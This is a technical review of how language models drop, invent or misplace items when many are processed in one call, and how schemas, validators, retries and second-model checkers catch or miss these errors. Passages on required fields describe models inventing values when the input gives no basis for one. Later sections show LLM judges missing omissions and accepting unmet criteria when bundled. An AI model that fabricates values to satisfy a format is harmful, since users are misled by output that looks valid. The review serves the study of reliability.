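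When the condition was birth in Ohio or Virginia, all 100 attempts wrongly included James Buchanan and Millard Fillmore, and 28 also left out Woodrow Wilson. Repeating the same two mistakes in every attempt suggests that the model was wrong about where Buchanan and Fillmore were born, rather than making an error while writing the list. The researchers had confirmed that the model could correctly give when each president took office, but had not tested it on birthplaces. They also did not ask it to label every president, so it is unclear whether labelling would have prevented these errors.

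### Names dropped and added in sorting

When a model sorts a list, every item has to reappear, so omissions and fabrications are easy to identify. In their main test with presidents, Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman gave GPT-4.1 lists of 2 to 43 names in random order, with 20 trials at each of ten list lengths. The model left out at least one name in 42 of the 200 trials and added at least one in 64.

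Omissions first appeared in lists of 15 names and were most common in lists of 25 and 30, where more than half of the trials had an omission. Additions were most common in the longest lists, affecting 85% of trials with 40 names and 95% with 43. The paper reports that neither error occurred with ten names or fewer, but its error counts show an average of one added name per list of ten. The list length at which additions begin is therefore uncertain.

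The added names were always real presidents. The researchers had left out Grover Cleveland and Donald Trump, who served non-consecutive terms, so when the prompt contained the other 43, only these two were left to add. The model apparently drew on the complete list it had learned in training. In shorter lists, it often added well-known recent presidents such as Barack Obama, and it most often dropped earlier ones such as James K. Polk.

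The same could happen with other familiar sets, such as countries or chemical elements. It is less likely with customer messages because there is no well-known complete list of them to recite. If the model drops one name and adds another, the output still has the right length, so the user has to compare the names as well as count them.

With reasoning, models stopped dropping and adding names here too. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking and GPT-5 at medium or high effort sorted every list perfectly. Without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made both errors much as GPT-4.1 did.

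### Answers to every item in bundles of up to 2,000

When Chen and colleagues asked twelve models for both an answer to every item and an exact total, they had the models write a JSON object with one numbered key per item. This let them distinguish wrong answers, wrong totals, missing or incorrect keys, and output that a program could not parse.

Wrong answers occurred even with two items per call. Above 100 items, calls with both wrong answers and a wrong total made up about 25% to 45% of failures. Parsing errors increased sharply above 200 items and reached nearly 30% at 2,000.

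The limit of 20,000 tokens per output may have caused many of the parsing errors, because an output that is cut off partway through is not valid JSON. An entry such as `"1234": 0,` takes roughly six tokens, so 2,000 entries need about 12,000. That leaves about 8,000 for the model's reasoning, if reasoning counts towards the limit.

Some calls had every item right but still gave the wrong total. Gemini 2.5 Flash got only 38% of totals right when it reported only the total, but when it had to answer every item, it got one or more items wrong in 13% of calls. Much of its difficulty was probably with counting, which a program could do without error from the individual answers.

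In 171 of the 4,620 calls, the model answered only some of the items. Nearly all of these were among the design's 1,260 calls with 500 items or more, so about 13% of calls that size had an omission. The model suggested smaller bundles in only 27 of the 171 calls. GPT-5 Nano did so in 19 of its 28 cases, and the other models did so in 8 of their 143.

The table shows how unevenly six models' wrong answers were spread across their calls. The last column comes from the version where the models had to give only a total.

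| Model | Calls with a wrong answer | Wrong answers per failed call | Invalid outputs, total only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 22.4% | 117.3 | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.3 | 35.6% | 53.8 | 2.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 21.0% | 49.5 | 2.9% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 11.2% | 10.3 | 7.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 8.2% | 5.8 | 16.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.4% | 5.5 | 4.2% |

Grok 4 Fast had about 20 times as many wrong answers per failed call as MiniMax M2.5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash. Part of the difference from MiniMax may be due to how the two models fail. Unparseable output adds no wrong answers to the count, so a model that produces it looks better in the third column than one that returns wrong answers in valid JSON. The wrong answers in valid JSON are worse for a user because no parsing error reveals them.

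Clustering also affects how many outputs a user has to inspect. If a typical bad call contains 117 wrong answers, checking a few items from each call has a good chance of exposing it, but the same check will usually miss a call with five wrong answers among 1,000.

### Which error is most common under which request

When a model has to label every item, wrong answers are more common than missing ones. Across the twelve models tested by Chen and colleagues, an average of 21% of calls contained a wrong answer and 3.7% had missing answers. These items were simple. Omissions may matter more in tasks that need long reasoning, since DeepSeek-R1 skipped whole problems in much smaller bundles of competition maths.

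When a model selects items, the most common error depends on the task. The number rules led mainly to omissions, the conditions on presidents mainly to wrong inclusions, and the letter tests to both. A count of selected items therefore can't be corrected by assuming it is too low.

The evidence favours labelling over selecting, but neither direct comparison resembles a large job with a current model. Wang and colleagues used real texts with older models, and *Judging Is Not Enumerating* used newer models with 15 words or numbers. Testing a current model with reasoning switched on, using several hundred real comments, would show whether the difference still matters.

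Labelling every item also requires more output than listing only those that qualify. If 20 of 1,000 comments are complaints, a list needs 20 ids and labelling needs 1,000 entries. But with labels you can see whether the model answered for every comment.

### Answers attached to the wrong item

None of these studies counts misalignments separately, so some of the wrong answers in their results may belong to other items.

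A single slip could produce a large cluster of errors. Suppose a model is marking 500 numbers as odd or even and skips number 300 but not its key. Keys 300 to 499 then each get the answer for the following number, and the model has to invent an answer for key 500. About half of the shifted answers will be right by chance, which leaves roughly 100 errors in an output with all 500 keys. Shifts like this could explain some of the very large clusters that Chen and colleagues found, but the team did not test for shifts.

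The arithmetic task would be useful for detecting misplaced answers. Most of the sums have different answers, so a correct answer under the wrong key would stand out. Shifting the answers by one place and rescoring them would show whether the model had miscalculated or put correct answers under the wrong keys.

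## Which errors do structured outputs and automatic checks catch?

If the shop asks for a plain list of labels, its program can count them and check that each is a permitted word. If the model also has to give each message's id and quote a few words from the message, the program can look for missing ids and check that each quote comes from the right message.

### How a schema restricts the output

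This schema describes the shop's labels:

```
{"type": "array",
 "items": {
   "type": "object",
   "properties": {
     "id": {"type": "integer"},
     "label": {"enum": ["complaint", "praise", "question"]}},
   "required": ["id", "label"]}}
```

The output must be a list of objects, each with a whole number as its id and one of three words as its label. A program can check it in three steps:

1. It parses the output, which means reading the text as JSON. A missing bracket or an output that stops partway fails here.
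2. It validates the result against the schema. An entry with no label fails, and so does one with the label "angry".
3. It compares the ids in the output with the ids of the messages in the prompt.

The third step is necessary because this schema does not list the messages. An empty list and a list with four entries for message 1 would both pass the first two steps.

Providers can also apply the schema while the model is writing. This is constrained decoding, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offer. As Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026), in *ExtractBench*, explain, the provider's software first turns the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for which tokens may come next. It then does the following for every token:

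1. The model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary.
2. The software sets the probability of every token that would break the rules to zero.
3. It scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and picks the next token from them.

If A is the set of allowed tokens, the new probability of an allowed token t is

P(t) / Σ P(u), summed over all u in A.

Suppose the model is about to label message 4, which is sarcastic, and each label is a single token. The model gives "unclear" a probability of 60%, "praise" 25% and "complaint" 15%. Without the constraint, it would most likely write "unclear", which validation would reject. The constraint rules out "unclear" and raises the probability of "praise" to 62.5%, so the output will be valid but probably wrong.

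### A list with the right length and 18 misplaced labels

Suppose a bundle has 25 messages and the model returns a plain list of labels. It skips message 8, labels the rest correctly and adds an invented label at the end.

| Place in the list | Message the label describes | Message the program gives it to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 1 to 7 | 1 to 7 |
| 8 to 24 | 9 to 25 | 8 to 24 |
| 25 | none | 25 |

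The list has 25 permitted labels, so it passes the count check in *Bulk prompts*. But 17 labels are matched with the wrong message, and one doesn't correspond to any message. In general, if the model skips item k of n and adds an extra label at the end, n − k + 1 labels are misplaced.

Many of the 18 misplaced labels will still look correct. With two equally common labels, about half will match the right label, so about nine are wrong and accuracy is 64%. With six equally common labels, about 15 are wrong.

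If 10% of messages are complaints, a misplaced label is still right 82% of the time. Only about three labels are then wrong, and accuracy is 87%, which might not alarm anyone. But the program misses 90% of the complaints in the shifted part of the list, because each one gets another message's label, which is "complaint" only 10% of the time.

### What an identifier adds

If the model has to write each message's id beside its label, the same slip can show up as a missing id. The output then has ids 1 to 7 and 9 to 25, and perhaps an id 26 that the shop never sent. The program can keep the 24 real answers, discard any invented one and send message 8 again.

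*PromptPack* (2026) describes a system for labelling advertisements that gives each advertisement title its own tags and an id, which the model must copy into its answer. The program can then match answers to titles even if the model reorders the answers or omits some.

*Double-Edged Sword or Sharp Tool?* (2026) uses stricter checks for bundles of 30 sentences from pupils' writing. The program requires 30 rows, a fixed number of fields in each, permitted labels, and ids in the same order as in the prompt. If any condition fails, it rejects the whole bundle and runs it again. This discards correct answers that the program could have matched by id, but no out-of-order output enters the data.

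Sending only the missing item again is cheaper, and a single-item call keeps new neighbours from changing its label.

A complete set of ids does not rule out a shift, because the model can skip a message's text and still write its id, as in the earlier example of odd and even numbers. The model can easily continue consecutive numbers without using the messages, but it would have to copy random codes such as "k7q" from the prompt, where each code appears beside its message. Random codes should therefore make shifts rarer, though none of these studies tested this.

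### Which check catches which error

The table applies when every answer has an id, a label and a short quotation from the item, and the program looks for the quotation only in the item with that id.

| Error | Parsing | Counting entries | Matching ids | Required fields | Matching quotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output stops partway | Yes | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |
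| One item is missing | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| One item is missing and another is invented | No | No | Yes | No | Only the invented one |
| An entry has no label | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Two items have each other's answers | No | No | No | No | If the quotations are swapped too |
| A value is made up | No | No | No | No | If the quotation is made up too |
| The right item has the wrong label | No | No | No | No | Rarely |

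Of these checks, only matching quotations compares an answer with the text of its item.

Models often change a comma or a space when they copy text, so programs usually accept a near match. *OpenNovelty* (2026), a system that compares research papers, splits the quotation and the source into tokens (words and punctuation) and looks for matching sequences. To measure similarity, it doubles the number of matching tokens and divides by the combined length of the two texts in tokens. It accepts a quotation with a confidence score above 0.6. If the model judges that an earlier paper refutes a claim of novelty but no quotation passes this test, the program withdraws the judgement.

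A check that accepts near matches can miss an important error. Suppose a source has "15 to 35 years" and the model quotes "25 to 35 years". Three of the four words in each phrase match, so the similarity is 6/8, or 0.75. Compared character by character, it is 0.93. Numbers and names therefore need an exact match, even if the rest of the quotation does not.

The threshold also affects the measured error rate. *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026) reports that 0.63% of quotations failed at a threshold of 70 out of 100, and 1.44% at 80. These rates exclude text about tables and figures, where failures were much more common.

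A short quotation also may not show which item in a bundle the model was labelling. For example, the word "late" appears in both message 1 and message 4. *BAIT* (2026), which tests whether models can find passages that bias a reader, has the same problem within single news articles, where a repeated claim can match in several places. A longer quotation is more likely to be unique.

Even a genuine quotation from the right item is little evidence that the label is correct. The model can quote a sarcastic "Thanks a lot" from message 4 and label it praise. A quotation is most useful when the answer is itself text, such as an order number. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which extracts legal reasoning from court decisions, can check citations by the number and year of the cited document, but describes free-text fields as hard to check automatically.

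### Does a required field expose a gap or fill it?

When a model must give an answer for every item, a program can detect a missing answer. The models in the letter tests also did better when they had to answer for every word.

But a model can fill a required field by making something up. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) gave thirteen models the same question about the same input and changed only the answer format. When the fields were required, ten of the thirteen invented a value every time. In one case, a model filled in a required sentiment field in all 40 attempts, although the input gave no basis for an answer.

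Offering "insufficient evidence" as a permitted answer helped only the frontier models. All nine open-weight models ignored it. Five of them also ran with constrained decoding, which guaranteed that they could choose this answer, but they never chose it in 203 trials on the three fields where they usually invented values. Usman tested a direct instruction not to infer sentiment on six models, and it failed with four of them.

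A required number of entries has a similar effect. *Padding to k* (October 2026) asked models to list things such as the requests in a document, and set a minimum length that was sometimes larger than the number of items to list. On documents where a model's list had been perfect without a minimum, stating one in the schema made the model pad about a third of its lists. When constrained decoding enforced the minimum, allowing "N/A" as an entry reduced padding from 90.1% to 51.0%. Most of the extra entries were real text from the document, so checking that each entry appears there would not expose them.

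Both studies tested information missing from a source, not items skipped in a bundle, but it is reasonable to infer that the same thing can happen with skipped items. If a schema requires 25 labels and the model has skipped message 8, it must write one more label to finish the list, which would produce the invented label in the example above. If the schema instead requires an entry for every id, the model must write a label beside id 8 even if the label isn't based on the message.

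The choice of fallback also affects whether a check can find the items the model could not handle. The prompt in *SO-Bench* (2025), which tests extraction from images, has rules for required fields that the model cannot fill. For ordinary text, the model should write "#", which a program can easily find. For a field with fixed options and no default, it should choose the first option, so under the shop's schema an unreadable message would be labelled a complaint. The prompt in *Bulk prompts* tells the model to label an organisation "Other" if it cannot make a good guess. "Other" is also the correct label for a pizza restaurant, so the label does not show which organisations the model could not classify.

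A safer schema would have separate values for "not found" and "not processed". "Not found" means that the model checked the item and it contains no answer. The model can return this value, though the results above suggest that it often won't. It is less clear that a model could return "not processed", because it may not detect that it has overlooked an item. The program can assign that value more reliably if the schema makes each entry optional and the program marks every missing id. This is also an inference, since no study here compares the two designs on bundled calls.

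### How many wrong values pass validation?

Most of the evidence on wrong values comes from tests in which the model fills in several fields about one document per call, rather than keeping 25 documents apart. The error rates below therefore do not measure the effect of bundling, but they do show that passing validation proves little about whether the values are correct.

Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, tested 21 models on 5,000 questions about short texts and on smaller sets of scanned documents and meeting transcripts. They switched reasoning off or set it as low as possible. The table shows five models' results on the short texts. A value counts as correct only if it matches the reference exactly and is in the right place.

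| Model | Outputs that pass the schema | Correct values | Outputs with every value correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 48.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.4% | 80.9% | 45.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.3% | 82.2% | 51.5% |
| GLM-4.7 | 97.2% | 83.0% | 52.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.8% | 69.3% | 37.6% |

In the paper's results, the share of wrong values ranges from 17% to 25% for models whose outputs pass the schema more than 97% of the time. The paper states this range as 17% to 31%, but the 31% is for GPT-OSS-20B, whose outputs passed only 85.8% of the time.

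Even the 17% to 25% range overstates the problem, because the scoring counts every value in an invalid output as wrong, although this hardly affects GPT-5.4. It also marks "United States" as wrong where the reference has "American", and an ISBN as wrong if it lacks the prefix "ISBN:". Other mismatches are real errors. For example, one meeting transcript gave the target market as people aged 15 to 35, but a model wrote "25 to 35". Either range is plausible in that field, so only a comparison with the transcript reveals the mistake.

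*Schema-Validated LLM Workflows* (Shapiro, Al-Khatib and colleagues, 2026) reports even more possible errors with GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model. A scoring program flagged 642 (54%) of 1,194 valid outputs for invoices and complaints and 370 of 609 valid answers to questions about company policy, but only 9 of 737 summaries. One wrong field was enough to flag an invoice, and no person had confirmed the flags. The 1,194 outputs also came from repeated runs on the same 100 invoices and complaints, so the 642 flags are not independent errors.

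### Does enforcing the schema make the answers better?

In *ExtractBench*, models produced fewer valid outputs with constrained decoding, even though it should at least make more outputs valid. Ferguson and colleagues gave six models 35 PDF documents and schemas with 12 to 369 fields. Of 210 outputs, 107 were valid when the schema was in the prompt, but only 77 were valid with the providers' structured output modes.

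Nearly all of the drop came from the résumé schema. Providers support only part of the JSON Schema standard, and all three rejected this schema, which had produced 26 valid outputs when it was in the prompt. On the other four schemas, valid outputs fell only from 81 to 77. Anthropic's two models dropped from 17 to 10, while the other four models rose from 64 to 67.

The effect on values was mixed. GPT-5.2's share of correct fields rose from 6% to 51% on research papers, mainly because few of its earlier outputs had been valid. GPT-5's share fell from 87% to 70% on credit agreements, though there were only ten of these documents. No model produced a valid output for the 369-field schema in either mode.

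A rejected schema is a visible failure, but Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner (2026) found in *LLMStructBench* that enforcing a schema can replace missing values with wrong ones. They had models extract data from 995 short messages, such as support requests and sick notes. In both conditions in the table, the prompt included the schema and a worked example. The second condition also enforced the schema. The counts are totals over all models.

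| Outcome | Schema in the prompt | Schema also enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Unusable outputs | 1,597 | 18 |
| Missing fields or values | 2,879 | 1,169 |
| Wrong values or extra fields | 14,171 | 20,652 |
| Entirely correct outputs | 7,791 | 7,646 |

Some of the additional wrong values come from outputs that could not be scored without schema enforcement. But this does not explain the results for the 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which had only one such output. When the schema was enforced, its entirely correct outputs fell from 433 to 364, outputs with a missing value almost disappeared, and outputs with a wrong value rose from about 540 to 631. The messages contained all the required information, so the model could have filled every field without inventing a value.

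The largest losses are in very small models. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) tested three models with fewer than 3 billion parameters on simple arithmetic, logic and similar tasks. Enforcing a schema raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100%, but the share of correct answers fell from 19.7% to 11.0%. Valid outputs with wrong answers rose from 49.5% to 88.9% of all outputs. One of the three models improved, because without enforcement it had often failed to produce valid JSON.

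In a separate test, a model with 1.5 billion parameters turned 200 requests into calendar entries. All its outputs were valid with or without enforcement, but the share of correct entries fell from 91.5% without enforcement to 48.0% with it. For example, the model entered 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting. Of the 104 wrong entries, 102 had only the duration wrong, so this may be a narrow fault in how that model writes numbers under that schema.

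Larger models seem less affected. Singh and colleagues tested three commercial models on 115 meeting transcripts, with and without enforcement. The share of correct values changed by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points. Enforcement changed how many outputs were valid, but hardly changed the accuracy of the valid ones. That accuracy, estimated roughly by dividing the share of correct values by the share of valid outputs, was 27.6% and 28.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 24.6% and 24.4% for Gemini 3 Flash, and 20.7% and 21.4% for GPT-5.4.

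Ray suggests letting the model reason freely and converting its answer to the required format afterwards. In a small test on four models, 40.7% of answers were correct this way, compared with 26.8% when the schema applied from the start. *PromptPack* uses tags and ids instead of a strict schema because a strict schema had made its system rank items less well.

### What a retry can fix

When a check fails, most systems send the request again. This works well for accidental format errors. In *From Judgments to Issues*, fewer than 3% of outputs had a syntax error and fewer than 5% broke the schema, and the program repeated each failed call until the output passed. If a valid output contains a wrong value, no check fails, so the system doesn't retry.

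Retries can also be wasteful if the error message is incomplete. Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, examined 3,997 outputs from nine OpenAI and Anthropic models that were given the schema only in the prompt. In the most common failure, the model put its JSON inside a code block, and the program could not parse the surrounding marks. After Verma removed the marks from these 681 outputs, only 48% were valid. Most of the others had a text field that was too long, which the original error message had not mentioned. A program that removes the marks before checking can report any remaining errors the first time.

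Sometimes the check is too strict. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote notes of 251 to 315 characters where the limit was 250, and a GPT-5.6 model wrote the identifier "888_7th_avenue" where identifiers had to start with a letter. In *ExtractBench*, 31 outputs were invalid because of an extra comma before a closing bracket. One such comma can make every answer in a bundled call unreadable, so a more tolerant parser would save many correct answers. Pipal and colleagues found that parse failures were common in the largest bundles for two GPT-5 models.

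Other failures recur every time an item is rerun. *BAIT* ran 50 articles through GPT-5.6 three times each with no worked examples in the prompt, and 15 of the 150 outputs (10%) were unusable. Four articles failed all three times, accounting for 12 of the 15. If a program drops such items, the remaining data are no longer a random sample. Keeping a list of the dropped ids lets researchers check whether the items have something in common.

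## Can a second model find the errors that remain?

Suppose the shop asks for a list of the complaints among its four messages, and the model returns messages 1 and 2. The list wrongly includes message 2, which praises the app, and omits message 4, which is a complaint. A second model can find the wrong entry by checking whether each listed message is a complaint. But it can't find the missing complaint from the list alone, so it also has to read the messages that were left out.

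This is easy with four messages, but the work grows with the number of items. If a model lists 20 complaints among 1,000 comments, a checker needs 20 judgements to test the entries and 980 to look for missing ones. The 980 judgements also produce more false alarms. Suppose five complaints are missing and the checker judges each comment correctly 98% of the time. It will probably find all five, but it will also flag about 20 of the other 975 comments, so only about one flag in five will be right.

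When a model labels every item, a program can find the missing ids. A second model is more useful for finding wrong labels, checking lists of selected items, and finding answers that leave out part of an item, such as one of three faults that a customer reports.

### Finding missing lines

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested how well models notice missing text. They deleted about 10% of the lines from poems, number sequences and proposed code changes. They then gave 14 models the original and shortened versions together, about 5,000 tokens on average, and asked which lines were missing. The table shows F1 scores for five of the models, as percentages.

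| Model | Poems | Numbers | Code changes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 | 42.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 38.7 | 29.5 | 23.1 | 30.4 |

Extra lines were much easier to find than missing ones. When the researchers inserted lines from *Harry Potter* into the poems, three models found them with F1 scores of nearly 99.5%. The same models scored between 30% and 74% on missing lines in poems. This is probably partly because a line from *Harry Potter* looks out of place in a poem, whereas deleting a line may leave text that still reads well.

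Models also tended to score lower when fewer lines were missing. This matters for bundled calls, which usually leave out only a few items if they leave out any.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it computes the next one. A deleted line leaves no tokens in the shortened version for the model to attend to. To test this, they marked each place where they had deleted a line, and scores rose by an average of 35.7%. The result fits their explanation, but a marker also shows the model where to look, which would help whatever the cause. In practice, a checker couldn't add these markers because it doesn't know where the gaps are.

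These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. Reasoning raised the average score by 7.6 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.7 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The number sequences closely resemble lists of ids. GPT-4.1 scored 57.5% on them, while a short program that compares the two lists finds every missing number. There is no reason to use a model for this job, even if newer ones now do as well as the program.

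### Reviewing lists with planted errors

Often there is no complete list to compare with. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen and colleagues took 240 lists of three to eight correct synonyms and made two flawed versions of each, one with two wrong words added and one with two correct words removed. They kept the correct list for comparison. Three Qwen2.5 models reviewed every version and proposed words to remove or add.

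| Reviewer | Wrong words caught | Missing words found | Removals per correct list | Additions per correct list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71% | 10% | 2.06 | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 86% | 15% | 1.83 | 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 86% | 38% | 1.09 | 5.46 |

The largest model found more of the missing words, but it also proposed far more additions, including an average of 5.5 per list for lists that were already correct. Some of these may be real synonyms, because the reference dictionary, WordNet, is incomplete.

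The reviewers also often removed correct entries, and each of these removals created a new omission. The smallest model deleted about two correct words from a typical correct list. The paper argues that a review that only removes entries leaves the number of omissions unchanged, but this is true only if the reviewer never removes a correct entry.

The researchers repeated the test with GPT-5.1, using both synonyms and the paper's letter tests. In the letter tests, the reviewer could see all 15 candidate words, so it could find every omission by checking each one. To adjust for false alarms, they subtracted the rate at which GPT-5.1 made the same kind of change to correct lists.

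| Task | Planted error | Detection rate | False-alarm rate on correct lists | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter tests | Wrong word | 94.3% | 64.0% | +30.3 |
| Letter tests | Missing word | 63.6% | 54.4% | +9.2 |
| Synonyms | Wrong word | 85.8% | 65.4% | +20.4 |
| Synonyms | Missing word | 56.9% | 84.2% | −27.3 |

GPT-5.1 was much better than the Qwen models at finding missing words, but it also changed most of the correct lists. Its net result for missing words in the letter tests, +9.2 points, is within the margin of error.

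The adjustment is harsh because any change to a correct list counts as a false alarm, while a detection requires the exact word that the researchers planted or removed. The −27.3 therefore means that a word added by this reviewer is weak evidence that the list was incomplete. It doesn't mean that GPT-5.1 found fewer missing synonyms than it would have by guessing, since a random addition would almost never be the missing synonym.

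Reasoning might help, since GPT-5.1 wrote almost perfect lists in the letter tests once it could reason first.

### How a review can spoil a correct total

Suppose 100 comments are complaints, and a model lists 80 of them along with 20 comments that are not complaints. The list has 20 omissions and 20 wrong entries. If a second model reviews it and performs like Qwen2.5 14B, about 17 omissions and 3 wrong entries remain. The table shows the list before and after review, leaving out the reviewer's false alarms.

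| | Before review | After review |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints on the list | 80 | 83 |
| Wrong entries | 20 | 3 |
| Complaints missing | 20 | 17 |
| Length of the list | 100 | 86 |

The review raises the share of correct entries in the list from 80% to 97%, but it also leaves the total 14 too low. Before the review, the total was right because the two kinds of error cancelled out. If the reviewer also removes correct entries, the total falls further.

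Someone who needs to reply to complaints would prefer the reviewed list, but someone who only needs to count them would be better off with no review, or with one that examines listed and unlisted comments equally well.

### Asking about each fact separately

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) studied omissions inside a single answer. AI scribes listen to a medical consultation and write the doctor's notes, and a second model often checks each note against the transcript. The researchers took notes they had checked against the transcripts and made versions with one error each, removing a fact in 293 versions and adding or changing something in 202.

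They tested eight simple checkers, which differed in whether the prompt asked about omissions, whether the answer was a verdict or a score, and whether the checker ran once or eight times. They measured how often a checker rated the flawed note below the correct version, counting ties as half. Random guessing would score 50%. The checkers scored 79% to 94% on added or changed content, but only 50% to 63% on omissions. The company's own commercial checker did no better, scoring 89% on added or changed content and 52% on omissions.

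In practice, a checker sees only one version of a note. Any of the eight designs that flagged notes with omissions much more often than correct notes also flagged about a third of the correct ones. Automatic prompt optimization did not solve this.

Listing the facts first worked better. The researchers built a system that lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note, then checks whether the note contains each one. They also tested a prompt that told the model to do both steps in one call and allowed it to reason. The table compares both methods with the best simple checker among those that rarely flagged correct notes.

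| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Correct notes that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Simple checker, eight runs | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One prompt with reasoning | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The researchers chose the flagging rules for the last two methods after seeing the results, so these rates may be somewhat optimistic. Even the best method missed nearly two thirds of the notes with omissions. If 100 of 1,000 notes had an omission, it would flag about 37 of them and 56 of the 900 correct notes, so about 40% of its flags would be right.

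The list of facts also has to be good. A cruder version checked about 62 facts per consultation, many of which no doctor would write down, and flagged 98.7% of the correct notes.

Reasoning explains part of the improvement. On a smaller set of notes, the single prompt correctly ranked 54.6% of the pairs with omissions without reasoning and 66.9% with it. The simple checkers all ran without reasoning, so the comparison between methods is not entirely fair to them.

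When a bundled call selects items, the checker can work through the original list. For example, if the call picks out complaints from a set of messages, a user can ask the checker whether each message is a complaint, rather than whether any complaints are missing. This means labelling every item again, which takes more work than reviewing a short list but avoids an open-ended search. For omissions within an item, the checker first has to list what the answer should contain.

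### When the checker's own work is bundled

A checker often has several questions about the same text, and many systems put them all into one call. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) measured how this affects the verdicts. Its benchmark, RuVerBench, has 2,458 human-labeled checks of whether a text meets a single criterion. The texts are research reports, which average 7,100 tokens, and records of coding agents at work, which average 49,400.

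The score is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of met criteria that the checker accepts and the share of unmet criteria that it rejects. Guessing gives 50%. With one criterion per call, the best model scored 94.7% on reports and 89.4% on coding records.

The next table shows how scores changed, in percentage points, when a call contained several criteria.

| Checker | Reports: 2 | Reports: 3 | Reports: 4 | Coding: 2 | Coding: 3 | Coding: 4 | Coding: 5 |
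|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | −1.7 | −2.6 | −1.1 | −20.0 | −25.6 | −31.3 | −19.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −2.6 | −6.5 | −1.9 | −8.9 | −27.8 | −26.0 | −31.6 |
| GLM-5.1 | +0.3 | −5.4 | −1.1 | −4.9 | −19.3 | −23.0 | −35.4 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | −0.2 | −4.9 | −0.8 | −1.9 | −11.5 | −15.7 | −25.8 |

Losses were small on reports but severe on coding records. Kimi K2.6 scored 84.3% on the full set of coding checks with one criterion per call. A loss of 31 points would lower that to about 53%, hardly better than guessing. Peng and colleagues suggest that losses are larger on coding records because the evidence for each criterion is spread over many steps.

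The exact sizes of these losses are uncertain because the bundling test used only a fifth of the benchmark, or about 170 coding checks, and only about 29 of them would be unmet criteria. The overall score is also an average over four categories, so a single changed verdict in a category with three unmet criteria moves the overall score by about four points.

Unreadable outputs may have added to the losses. Peng and colleagues replaced each unreadable verdict with a random one, so one unreadable bundled output would make several verdicts random. But every model they tested lost accuracy on coding records with four or five criteria per call, so the harm from bundling is probably real.

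A loss like this might not show up in ordinary accuracy. In the full benchmark, 83% of the coding criteria are met. Suppose a checker is right on 84% of the met criteria and 84% of the unmet ones, and bundling then makes it accept every met criterion but reject only 6% of the unmet ones. Its balanced accuracy falls from 84% to 53%, but its ordinary accuracy stays at 84%. It still agrees with human labels most of the time, but it misses 94% of the unmet criteria, so it is of little use for finding errors.

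*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a shift of this kind in a small model. Two models checked answers to medical and scientific questions against either one criterion per call or all the criteria together. Bundling made the smaller model, Qwen2.5 3B, accept more criteria at every position in the list, with the largest increases in the early and middle positions. It recognised more of the met criteria but rejected fewer of the unmet ones. The larger model, GPT-OSS-20B, changed much less.

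Bundling also made the small model's scores less useful for comparing answers. In two training runs on science questions, it raised the share of tied scores from 33% to 57% in one run and from 26% to 64% in the other. A checker that accepts most criteria gives many answers the same high score.

Zhang and colleagues had no human labels for these criteria, so they used the majority verdict of three stronger models instead. Their accuracy figures therefore measure agreement with other models, which may share some of the checker's mistakes. The increase in acceptance doesn't depend on the majority verdicts, because it comes from comparing the same model's verdicts in single and bundled calls.

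With caching, separate checks need not cost much more than bundled ones. Suppose a checker applies five criteria to a coding record of 49,400 tokens. One bundled call reads the record once, while five separate calls without caching read 247,000 tokens. If the record comes first in the prompt and the provider charges a tenth of the normal price for reused text, reading it five times costs as much as reading about 69,000 tokens at full price, or 40% more than the bundled call. The model also writes its reasoning separately for each criterion, which adds to the cost.

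### Do different models make the same mistakes?

A user can also give the items to a second model and compare its answers with the first model's. With yes-or-no questions, the two models disagree whenever exactly one is wrong, so the comparison misses only the errors they share.

Peng and colleagues compared the mistakes of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. The overlap between their errors averaged 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding records. If this means shared errors as a proportion of all the errors that either model made, and if two models make equally many, then the share of one model's errors that the other also makes is

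2J / (1 + J),

where J is the overlap. This gives 28% on reports and 34% on coding records. A second model would therefore expose about 72% and 66% of the first model's errors.

Judging by their scores, the two models were wrong on roughly 7% and 13% of checks. If their errors were independent, each model would be wrong at about its overall rate on the checks the other got wrong. The actual rates on those checks are around three to four times as high, but a different model still catches most of the errors.

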